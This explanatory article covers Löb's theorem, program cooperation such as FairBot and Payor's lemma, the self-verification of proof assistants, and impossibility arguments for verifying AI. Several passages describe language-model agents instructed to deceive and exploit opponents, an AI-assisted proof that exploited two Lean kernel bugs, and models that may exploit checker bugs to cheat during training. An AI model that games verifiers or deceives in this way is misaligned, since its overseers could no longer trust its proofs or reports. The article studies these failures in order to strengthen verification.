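FairBot is also *unexploitable* if PA is sound, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This is because it cooperates only after proving in PA that the opponent cooperates. A FairBot that uses PA + ¬Con(PA) can be exploited. It can prove that PA is inconsistent, so it cooperates with an opponent that cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, that opponent defects.

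### Limited searches

FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, which no real machine can do. A practical version, FairBotₖ, checks only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if none of them proves that its opponent will cooperate. One might expect two copies playing each other to run out of proofs and defect. Andrew Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

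The correct answer follows from the length-limited form of Löb's theorem, in the general version that Critch proves in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose T proves

for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).

Then there is a threshold above which T proves p(k) for every k at once.

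T must be able to describe any computable function, write the number k in roughly log k symbols, and use abbreviations in its proofs. Let E(n) be an upper limit on the number of symbols T needs to prove that a given proof of n symbols exists. Then f(k) must grow faster than E(c·log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed proof system, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k. For FairBotₖ, f(k) = k, which is more than enough.

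The proof follows Löb's but keeps track of lengths.

1. Choose a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but much more slowly than f(k).
2. Construct a self-referential statement L(k), equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
3. For large k, a proof of L(k) within the limit g(k) could be turned into a proof of p(k) within the limit f(k). By the assumption, p(k) would then be true. This is what L(k) states, so T proves L(k) for all large k.
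4. That general proof has a fixed length. To obtain a proof for one particular k, T only has to add a few lines containing the number k, which takes about log k symbols.
5. For large k the result is shorter than g(k). So L(k) has a proof within its own limit, and p(k) follows.

If p(k) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy", the theorem implies two copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch extends this to programs with different code and different limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other does, and its limit must allow longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer.

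Programs that always halt can therefore approve each other. To learn how large k must be, Levine suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak theory, and finding the smallest k at which they cooperate.

Going through every possible proof would also take time exponential in k. But Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the designers put the right proof first, both programs find it immediately. One program could also send this proof to the other as a certificate.

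### Lenient rules that lead to defection

Critch and colleagues compare four programs, each of which searches for proofs of at most k symbols. The last column holds for large k.

| Program | Rule | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | Defect unless there is a proof that the other cooperates | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | Cooperate unless there is a proof that the other defects | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the other cooperates" | Both cooperate |
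| DIMCID | Defect if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the other defects" | Both defect |

DUPOC is another name for FairBotₖ. Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other and two CUPODs defect, even though CUPOD seems kinder because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it, while DUPOC sometimes does. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted defection.

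The limit k on proof length can reverse a result. A CUPOD restricted to ten symbols cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of that defection is so short. Exact certainty matters less than k. Suppose a program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least ½, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, so at least 90% when q is 95%.

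These programs are hard to analyse even for specialists. Critch and colleagues include an exercise, marked "easy", about DIMCID and a program that always cooperates, and their answer is that both cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* refutes this with Löb's theorem. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the other defects". Because T can prove that the opponent cooperates, this statement is equivalent to "I defect", so DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that it defects. By the length-limited theorem, such a proof exists for large k, so DIMCID defects while its opponent cooperates.

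The same paper settles what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. It uses a version of PA with a symbol for each action and axioms that treat the two symbols alike. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The exchange also turns each program's code into the other's, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. Since DUPOC is unexploitable, it defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever k is. The Lean kernel checked this result as part of a formalization of about 159,000 lines, most of which Claude models wrote.

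### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a simpler way to get mutual approval. His lemma is that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. The proof needs only the first two derivability conditions.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | elementary logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | D1 and D2 applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
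| 5 | □(□x → x) | D1 applied to line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 5 and 3 |

Löb's theorem would give x directly from line 4, but its proof requires D3 and a specially constructed self-referential sentence. Payor's proof requires neither, but it makes a stronger assumption, which designers can satisfy by choosing the programs' rules.

Let x be the statement that all three programs in a group approve. Each program approves if it finds a proof of □x → x, which says that if their joint approval is provable, they all approve. From the three source codes, T proves □(□x → x) → x, so by the lemma all three approve. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* presents this theorem and estimates that the approach is about three times as efficient as using Löb's theorem, judged by the length and complexity of the proofs.

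Each program's rule is still self-referential, because it refers to a group that includes the program itself. Löb's theorem also still explains why another program can't exploit the group. If T proves □x → x, then T proves x. So if T is sound, a program that follows the rule approves only when all the others do.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* translates □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that the group cooperates whenever there is a proof that it will. A group can be trustworthy in this sense and still do harm, for example if it consists of three programs that cooperate to wipe a disk.

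### A rule that also tests safety

Mutual approval is evidence of safety only if each program tests something besides the other's verdict. The obvious test to add is whether T proves a safety claim from the other program's source code, such as "B never writes outside its directory". A then approves B exactly when T proves both b and Safe(B), and B approves A exactly when T proves both a and Safe(A).

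If T proves both safety claims, it can also prove that these proofs exist. Each program then needs only a proof that the other approves, so T again proves □b → a and □a → b, and by Löb's theorem both programs approve.

Suppose instead that T proves Safe(A) but not Safe(B). Then A doesn't approve B, so a is false. If T is sound, it doesn't prove a, so B doesn't approve A either. The same happens with the roles reversed. If T proves neither safety claim, both searches fail. So if T is sound, the programs approve each other exactly when T proves that both are safe.

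All the evidence of safety comes from the added condition. The condition about the other's verdict only ensures that approval is mutual, which is useful if neither company wants to open its system to a partner that won't do the same.

The new rule does not establish that B's other approvals are sound. If Safe(B) included the claim that B approves only safe programs, the Löbian obstacle would return, because B acts on proofs in T. A can still test B's judgement on an example.

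FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect without being punished. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if its opponent provably cooperates with it and provably defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot is unexploitable, and it cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

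For the approval programs, the test case could be the disk-wiping program w, modified to approve everyone. A now also requires a proof that B rejects w. If B follows the original rule, it approves w, because T proves that w approves B, so A rejects B. If B also requires a proof of safety, it rejects w, because T has no proof of Safe(w).

But T can't prove that B rejects w, since a consistent T never proves that a sentence is unprovable. A must use T + Con(T) for this part of the rule, which is enough because T refutes Safe(w). PrudentBot uses PA + Con(PA) for its second test for the same reason. Two programs that both follow the full rule still approve each other if T proves that both are safe.

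The test is harder to carry out when proof searches are limited in length. Proving that no proof of up to k symbols exists may take more than k symbols, and it is unknown whether about k would be enough in cases like this. Critch and colleagues list a length-limited PrudentBot among their open problems.

Passing one test is also weak evidence. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* includes a program that cooperates with everyone except one opponent, which it recognises by its exact source code. B could recognise w in the same way, reject it, and approve every other dangerous program. To rule this out for all programs at once, A would need a stronger theory.

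### Experiments with language models

Few programs have managed to analyse arbitrary opponents in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played randomly. Language models can instead read a program and predict what it will do without proving anything.

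In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models predict a program's behaviour from its code. For each of 239 programs written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2% of the time after they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models did worse on programs that make random choices.

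In the second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage the agents submitted new programs, which could read each other's code and then played ten rounds. Before the next stage, each agent saw its opponent's last program and the results. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times in the Prisoner's Dilemma and ten times in a coin-collecting game on a grid.

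The deceptive agents did not clearly outperform their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only a moderate amount to agents that tried to exploit them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximized their score always took over.

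The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents turned to simple strategies that respond to the opponent's earlier moves. This kind of cooperation needs repeated rounds, whereas FairBot cooperates in a single round. The experiment also used no formal proofs, so it doesn't test whether language models would reach mutual approval through Löb's theorem.

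Real agents may see only part of each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* simulates this with eight fixed programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD. Each program receives only a probability distribution over its possible opponents, and a "transparency" score runs from 0, for no information, to 1, for certainty. In one series, a program cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80% to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

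The paper also proves that partial information about the other player can make no difference. If players don't randomize, and each can make its program choose any action in the actual game without changing what the other player observes, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. The result may apply to an agent that inspects only its partner's behaviour on known test inputs.

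Glass replaced programs with written strategies. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and either shares a sum equally or takes all of it. Glass wrote nine strategies, and Claude Opus 4.6 decided what the dictator would do in each of the 81 pairings, including those of a strategy with itself. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78. The strategy that always takes everything had the lowest total payoff, and the one that always shares had the second lowest.

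The winner was Mirror, which shares exactly when the other strategy would share with it. This rule doesn't mention proofs, and when Mirror meets itself, both sharing and taking are consistent with it. All three models chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the judging model rather than the strategy, so a different judge might choose taking.

Another strategy, Chivalry, avoids the circle by treating each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. That treatment doesn't depend on Chivalry's own decision. Chivalry came third. It took from two strategies that shared with it, because both would have taken from someone who always shares.

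## How do real proof checkers verify themselves?

Proof assistants such as Lean are real programs that do much the same job as the imaginary approval programs A and B. A proof assistant accepts a sentence only if the sentence has a valid proof in a fixed theory. Its developers would like a proof that it never accepts anything false. Several groups have tried to produce such a proof, sometimes using the same proof assistant they were checking.

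Most proof assistants are large, but their designers try to make the reliability of their verdicts depend only on a small part called the *trusted kernel*. HOL Light, for example, has a kernel of about 400 lines. The rest of the program, including the code that searches for proofs, can create a theorem only by calling the kernel. A mistake outside the kernel may prevent HOL Light from finding a proof, but it should not lead to a false theorem.

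Even a small kernel can go wrong in several ways. Myreen and Davis, in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, list three things to prove about a proof assistant:

- Its logic is sound.
- Its source code follows the rules of that logic.
- The system that runs the source code does so correctly.

The last two claims are about programs. If the logic is a theory T, T can often prove them and conclude that whenever the program accepts P, P has a T-proof. The parent in the tiling model could also prove this much about its offspring. A consistent T cannot prove the first claim, because that claim implies that T is consistent.

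### HOL Light inside HOL Light

HOL Light's theory is higher-order logic (HOL), which can make claims about functions and sets as well as numbers. It is much stronger than PA and weaker than ZFC. In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to check a detailed model of its own kernel. HOL cannot prove Con(HOL), so Harrison proved two similar statements:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
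- HOL with an extra axiom about large sets proves that HOL is consistent.

The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many basic objects. Without it, one can interpret HOL as having a single basic object and two truth values. Every type built from these, such as the functions from truth values to truth values, is finite, and all the types fit inside one infinite set. Full HOL has such a set, so it can describe this interpretation and prove that HOL without the axiom is consistent.

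With the axiom, the basic objects form an infinite set. HOL also has a type for the subsets of that set, another for the sets of those subsets, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any single set can hold all these types. Harrison's extra axiom states that such a set exists, which ordinary set theory can prove.

Neither result proves Con(HOL) in HOL, but Harrison argues that they cover most of the errors people worry about. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming variables, and such a bug leads to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity.

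HOL treats "x of type bool" and "x of type α" as different variables with the same name. A function that takes the first x as its input and returns the second is constant, because it ignores its input. The rules allow a user to replace the type α with bool throughout. If the kernel does this without first renaming one of the variables, the two become one, and the constant function turns into a function that returns its input. The kernel's code for renaming is intricate. Harrison proved that the method is correct.

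The proof left out HOL Light's rules for defining new constants and types. It also simplified OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in. OCaml let programs change a piece of text after creating it, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains that somebody could use this to edit a theorem after the kernel had proved it. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2016) extended the soundness proof to the rules for definitions. *HOL in HOL* (2026) again treats consistency both with and without the axiom of infinity.

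A bug in HOL Light could have let through a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would affect this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a similar logic but very different code, so a bug would have to affect both programs to go unnoticed.

### Verified down to the machine code

Milawa is a proof assistant that Jared Davis designed to improve itself. Its kernel has about 2,000 lines of Lisp and includes a proof checker that accepts only the most basic steps. A user can replace this checker with a faster one that takes larger steps. Before the switch, Milawa requires a proof that any sentence the new checker accepts could also be proved using the original checker. Davis repeated this until Milawa had a checker that could, for instance, simplify a whole formula in one step. The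 proofs for this sequence contain about 13,000 theorems and take up 8 gigabytes.

After a switch, Milawa records P as a theorem as soon as the new checker accepts it. Moore explains in *Milawa* that nobody has to write out the long proof in basic steps, because Davis proved that one always exists. Weaver suggested a similar rule, under which the machine M would act on a proof of □P as well as on a proof of P.

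Milawa can approve successors because it only has to prove that they follow its own logic, T, not that T's theorems are true. The Löbian obstacle still limits which successors it can approve. Suppose a new checker accepts P whenever it receives a T-proof of □P. If T is sound, this checker proves nothing that the original could not. But to install it, Milawa would need a T-proof of □□P → □P for every P, which Löb's theorem rules out if T is sound. A checker that adds Con(T) as an axiom fails for the simpler reason that it proves more than the original.

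Myreen and Davis later proved all three parts of Milawa's correctness in HOL4, another proof assistant for HOL. Milawa's logic is much weaker than HOL. Its most complicated rule is induction along the ordinals up to ε₀, and HOL4 can prove that this rule is sound. They combined this result with proofs about Milawa's source code and about the 7,500 lines of machine code in Jitawa, the Lisp system that runs it. Together, these proofs show that Milawa running on Jitawa prints only true theorems. They found mistakes in Milawa's code, but none that would have let it prove something false. The result still depends on HOL4 being correct and on the processor working as they modelled it.

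In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) verified a clone of HOL Light down to the machine code. The clone, also called Candle, runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* states the main theorem, that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic.

HOL4 can prove that Candle's theorems are valid without contradicting Gödel's theorem, even though the two systems use essentially the same logic. "Valid" means true in every suitable model of HOL, and HOL4 can prove this without proving that such a model exists. If there were none, even 0 = 1 would count as valid. HOL4 would need an extra axiom to construct a model, just as Harrison needed one. Candle's proof therefore rules out errors in its code but not an inconsistency in HOL.

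### The Rocq and Lean checkers

Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean use *type theory*, in which a proof is a kind of program and the statement it proves is its type. To check a proof, the kernel often has to decide whether two expressions compute to the same result, which it may do by running them.

The MetaRocq project has developed a checker for Rocq's type theory in Rocq itself and proved it correct, assuming that computations in that theory always end. If Rocq is consistent, it cannot prove this assumption, because the assumption implies that Rocq's theory is consistent. If there were a proof of a contradiction, running it would eventually produce a proof in simplest form, and one can show that no proof in simplest form establishes a contradiction.

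Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, notes that MetaRocq also takes for granted the part of the kernel that decides which recursive definitions are allowed. That part has caused soundness bugs in the past. MetaRocq cannot yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks two features the library uses. But the project has already found a bug in Rocq.

Carneiro's own project, Lean4Lean, is a checker for Lean written in Lean. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a construction that makes some of Lean's computations run forever, so Lean4Lean stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls to its main functions. Carneiro therefore only has to prove that any answer it gives is right. The limit may make Lean4Lean reject a valid proof, but cannot make it accept an invalid one. In practice the limit is high enough for all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Checking Mathlib and the libraries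 it depends on took 59 minutes, compared with 45 for Lean's official kernel, which is written in C++.

The proof of Lean4Lean's correctness is unfinished. Carneiro has verified the main checking functions for a fixed collection of earlier definitions, but not the code that adds new ones. The proof also doesn't cover *inductive types*, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, the natural numbers are defined by saying that each one is either 0 or one more than another natural number. The proof relies on some unproved conjectures about Lean's type theory. Carneiro published a proof of several of these in 2019, but it contained an error.

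The 2019 work also included a proof, which does not depend on the conjectures, that Lean's theory is consistent. The proof assumes that ZFC remains consistent with axioms for any finite number of *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations, such as taking all subsets. The proof was for Lean 3 and does not apply directly to Lean 4, which changed some of the rules.

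### A proof assistant that can trust its successors

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) tried to implement in HOL4 the inference from "P has a proof" to P, which the Löbian obstacle blocks. They started from Harrison's work and distinguished between *outer HOL*, in which they wrote their proofs, and *inner HOL*, the description of HOL that those proofs are about. The argument has four steps.

1. Assume that outer HOL has a type large enough to contain a model of inner HOL. This is intended to be equivalent to assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists.
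2. Prove that everything inner HOL proves is true in the model.
3. For a particular sentence P, prove that if P is true in the model, then P is true in outer HOL.
4. Conclude that if inner HOL proves P, then P.

Step 3 is necessary because the model contains its own version of every object. A claim about the model's version of a reservoir controller is useful only if it matches the corresponding claim about the controller in outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that produces the proof for each P automatically.

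A parent that uses outer HOL can therefore trust an offspring that uses inner HOL, but each generation would again be weaker than the last. To avoid this, Fallenstein and Kumar adapted parametric polymorphism. They assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and let the agents prove their claims for an unspecified number of levels, much as agents that use Tκ prove safety for an unspecified number of steps.

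Fallenstein and Kumar showed that a real proof assistant can carry out this kind of reasoning if its users accept a strong enough axiom. They provided methods for proving claims about agents, but did not create an agent that builds successors.

### False theorems

Harrison's slides for the 2006 paper describe a "robust view" that bugs in proof assistants are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. This was reasonable when the people writing proofs were trying to avoid mistakes. In July 2026, however, Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, as did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker.

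The fault in Lean was in the code for *nested* inductive types, such as a tree in which every branching point holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a type by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If part of the original description was not used in building the type's members, the kernel left that part out of the auxiliary type before checking it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of any statement. Lean's normal input system would have rejected the expression, but users can also write programs that send definitions directly to the kernel.

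Nanoda did check that part of the description. But the old version had a different bug and wrongly accepted the expression that Lean failed to check. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes the Lean developers' account. The Lean developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a short example of the bug, and classified it as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's theory. Nanoda's developers had fixed their own bug a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

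AI also helped people find other faults in Lean that summer. Lean's July release notes (2026) describe one in the kernel, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another outside it.

| Reported in 2026 | Fault | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel failed to reject stray variables in some definitions | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol |
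| 28 July | The kernel failed to check part of some nested types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance |
| September | A function outside the kernel, which extracts part of a text, had a bug | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 |

All three faults were in the code. The third let someone write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct, although the fault was not in the kernel.

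Carneiro had found an earlier bug in Lean by attempting a proof rather than testing programs. To save time, Lean stores a number with each expression that indicates whether the expression contains certain variables. Carneiro tried to prove that this number was always correct, failed, and so discovered the problem. The number has a limited size, and an expression with enough layers exceeded it. Lean then printed an error message but continued with the value 0, which indicates that the expression contains none of these variables. An expression with about 17 million layers around a variable was enough to derive a contradiction.

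Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have also had soundness bugs. Some errors were in the theory. For instance, early versions of HOL let users define a constant c as "all objects of type α are equal", even though c itself did not mention α. This makes c true when α has one object and false when it has two, so even a kernel that followed this rule perfectly would prove a contradiction.

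### What a second checker adds

If two groups separately write checkers for the same theory, they are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Lean's developers (2026) list several independent kernels, including two written in Rust, and encourage people to write more. When two kernels give different results for the same proof, at least one of them has a bug. The developers also run the Lean Kernel Arena, which tests kernels on valid and invalid proofs. One experimental kernel rejected all 49 of the invalid proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda*.

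A second checker helps less if some of its code is copied from the first. Lean4Lean had the official kernel's bug with nested types because Carneiro had translated that part of the kernel's code. And if Lean's theory were inconsistent, every correct checker would accept a proof of 0 = 1.

The protection that two checkers provide is also hard to estimate. Suppose each wrongly accepts one in a thousand invalid proofs. If the errors are independent, both accept only one in a million. But this calculation applies only if the proofs come from a source that is not trying to fool the checkers. An AI system that knows about a bug in each can look for a single proof that exploits both, as the Collatz disproof did. The attack still required two separate bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it.

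For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator. It runs the submitted code in an isolated environment and exports the resulting proof as plain data, so the code can't interfere with the kernel while the kernel checks the proof. It also compares the theorem with a trusted statement of what the proof was supposed to establish. Comparator was enough to stop attacks that used the bug of 22 July but not those that used the bug of 28 July, according to Lean's notice about the second bug. Lean's August release notes mention other bugs that Comparator misses unless the user also runs an independent checker such as nanoda.

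Bugs like these matter more when developers use Lean to train AI. Training that rewards a model for every proof Lean accepts also rewards it for exploiting bugs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* notes that OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and that it is unclear whether people found them deliberately or models found them while trying to cheat. Its two authors have bet against each other on whether, within a year, an AI-generated false proof will pass Comparator and survive at least two days of expert scrutiny, though both expect AI to find more bugs.

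### Gödel's theorem or ordinary bugs?

So far, ordinary bugs have caused much more trouble than Gödel's theorem. Almost all the false theorems described here came from errors in code. The exception came from HOL's faulty rule for definitions, also an ordinary mistake, which the designers could correct without making the theory stronger.

Comparing by the number of false theorems is slightly unfair, because Gödel's theorem never makes a checker accept one. It forces developers to assume something they can't prove. Harrison assumed that a large set exists, MetaRocq assumes that computations end, and Carneiro's consistency proof relies on inaccessible cardinals. These are substantial assumptions, but none has led to a known false theorem.

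A complete proof that Lean's kernel follows its theory would have exposed the bug behind the Collatz disproof. Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a proof, but as of July 2026 nobody had finished one, and inductive types were among the parts still missing. A proof that the theory is consistent would not have prevented the disproof, since the theory was not at fault.

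## Do these theorems show that powerful AI cannot be verified?

Milawa and Candle were designed to be easy to verify. Nobody builds large AI systems that way, and several recent papers argue that verifying such systems is mathematically impossible. Most of these arguments rely on Rice's theorem rather than Löb's.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, which an algorithm can easily check.

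The proof uses the *halting problem*. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can always determine whether another program will halt. Suppose a program H could do this. Then we could write a program D that takes the code of any program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own code. If p would halt, D runs forever. If p would not, D halts. When given its own code, D would therefore halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

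Suppose a verifier V could always tell whether a program ever writes outside its directory. V could then solve the halting problem for any program p.

1. Write a new program that simulates p without letting it touch any files.
2. Make the new program write outside its directory if the simulation ends.
3. Ask V whether the new program is safe. It is unsafe exactly if p halts.

So V cannot exist either. The same method works for other properties of behaviour, with a suitable action in step 2.

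A verifier that searches for T-proofs avoids the contradiction because for some programs it never returns an answer. If T is consistent, some safe programs have no proof of safety in T. Otherwise one could decide safety by running the candidate alongside the proof search until either the candidate wrote outside its directory or the search found a proof that it was safe.

Rice's theorem is about the collection of all programs and does not identify any single program that nobody can verify. The Löbian obstacle concerns a particular reasoner, such as the approval program A, whose code may be short and well understood. T cannot prove that A approves only safe programs, but the stronger theory T+1 can. Moving to T+1 does not remove the limit in Rice's theorem, because T+1 also fails to prove some safe programs safe. Designers can avoid that limit, however, by choosing a program they have proved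 safe.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI. A general AI can carry out any computation, so the paper concludes that no algorithm can certify its safety in general.

For a system that does not change, this is just Rice's theorem, which is about all programs at once and does not imply that a particular AI is impossible to verify. The agent behind the pump guard may be able to perform any computation, yet PA proves that the pump never receives a number above 100. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked, at least in principle.

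The paper's main new result is about self-modification. Let Φ be the procedure by which a system rewrites itself, so that Φ(x) is the code of the version that follows x. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- If two programs behave alike, their successors also behave alike.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.

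Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because having the same status as its successor is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others do not.

Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe, even when we know that the present one is. An example in the paper shows that this does not follow. The example counts a program as safe if it gives an answer to every input. Φ produces a next version that copies the present version's answer to input 0 and gives no answer to any other input. The next version is therefore never safe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe also knows that the next one is not. The theorem holds in this case only because no algorithm can tell which programs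 are safe.

The inference does hold for some other ways of rewriting code. Suppose the old version answers 1 to question n if some program p halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Both answers are harmless. The new version goes through the old version's answers in order and wipes the disk if it reaches a 1. The new version is then safe exactly when p never halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every p.

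Designers don't have to allow such rewrites. They can require a proof that the new version is safe and keep the old version if there is none, much as Milawa requires a proof before it switches to a new checker. If the theory behind the proofs is sound, every version will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem does not apply to a system that can make only certain permitted changes, but regards this as a loss of generality. The loss depends on how many useful changes lack a proof, and the Löbian obstacle is one reason a proof may be missing.

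The paper also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. A weaker supervisor sees only part of the system's behaviour, and the system can misbehave elsewhere. An equally powerful supervisor is another general AI that rewrites itself, so it needs its own supervisor, and the regress of verifiers continues.

The claim about weak supervisors rests on a theorem about testing. If a supervisor looks at a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs at each stage, there is a sequence of programs that behave correctly on exactly those inputs and wrongly on all the others. These programs are designed to pass a particular series of tests. The theorem shows a real risk in relying on tests, but a verifier can also read code, as in the proof about the pump guard. The claim about powerful supervisors assumes that they can rewrite themselves freely, which designers could forbid.

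### Accurate, trusted and as capable as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that no AI system can have all of the following properties:

- It is *safe*, which here means that it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted*, which means that people assume it is safe in this sense.
- It is an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which means that whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

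A system that makes only true claims can still do harm, for example by giving someone accurate instructions for making a poison. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a later version of the paper for the FORC 2026 conference, uses "accurate" instead of "safe" and "human-level reasoning" instead of "AGI".

The proof constructs a problem that the system cannot solve. Let S be an AI system that tries to tell whether programs always halt, and suppose for simplicity that S itself always gives an answer. The following program is called Gödel_program:

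1. Run S on the code of Gödel_program.
2. If S answers "always halts", run for ever.
3. Otherwise, halt.

In step 1, the program refers to itself by passing its own code to S. If S answered "always halts", the program would run for ever, making the answer false. So if S is accurate, it never gives this answer, and the program halts. People who trust S can therefore prove that the program halts, but S cannot give the correct answer. The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to answer.

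People have an advantage here because they can assume that S is accurate. If S also assumed this, it would conclude that the program halts, give that answer and be wrong. The difference is like the one between T+1 and T, and has little to do with human intelligence. A second AI system that assumed S was accurate could solve the problem too. S could even prove the conditional statement "if S is accurate, the program halts". Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to show that human reasoning is superior in general.

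The result applies to every system S, but only through a program designed around that system. If the developers teach S the right answer, they create a new system, S′, which has its own Gödel_program. As the paper notes, S might still solve a vast number of other problems.

The same method works for harmful behaviour. Suppose S classifies programs as harmful or harmless. A program can run S on its own code and do something harmful if and only if S outputs "harmless". An accurate S never outputs "harmless" for this program, so the program is harmless, and people who trust S can prove that it is. This version assumes that S always finishes and does nothing harmful while it runs.

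Another version applies to searches with a time limit. For any number t, there is a program that runs S to check whether the program itself will still be running after t steps, and halts only if S outputs "yes". If S output "yes" well before step t, the program would halt before step t, making the output false. An accurate S must therefore output "don't know" or take almost t steps. People who trust S need only a short proof to show that the program will still be running after t steps, however large t is.

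None of this shows that people cannot verify S. The argument starts with a system that people trust, and their trust may be based on a proof. It shows that even a verified system cannot solve some problem that its users can. This limit may not matter for a system that controls a reservoir.

### Building systems that halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no algorithm can verify every AI system, and concludes that designers should build in safety from the beginning. They could start with a few components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. This produces infinitely many systems, all of them safe, and Rice's theorem does not prevent it.

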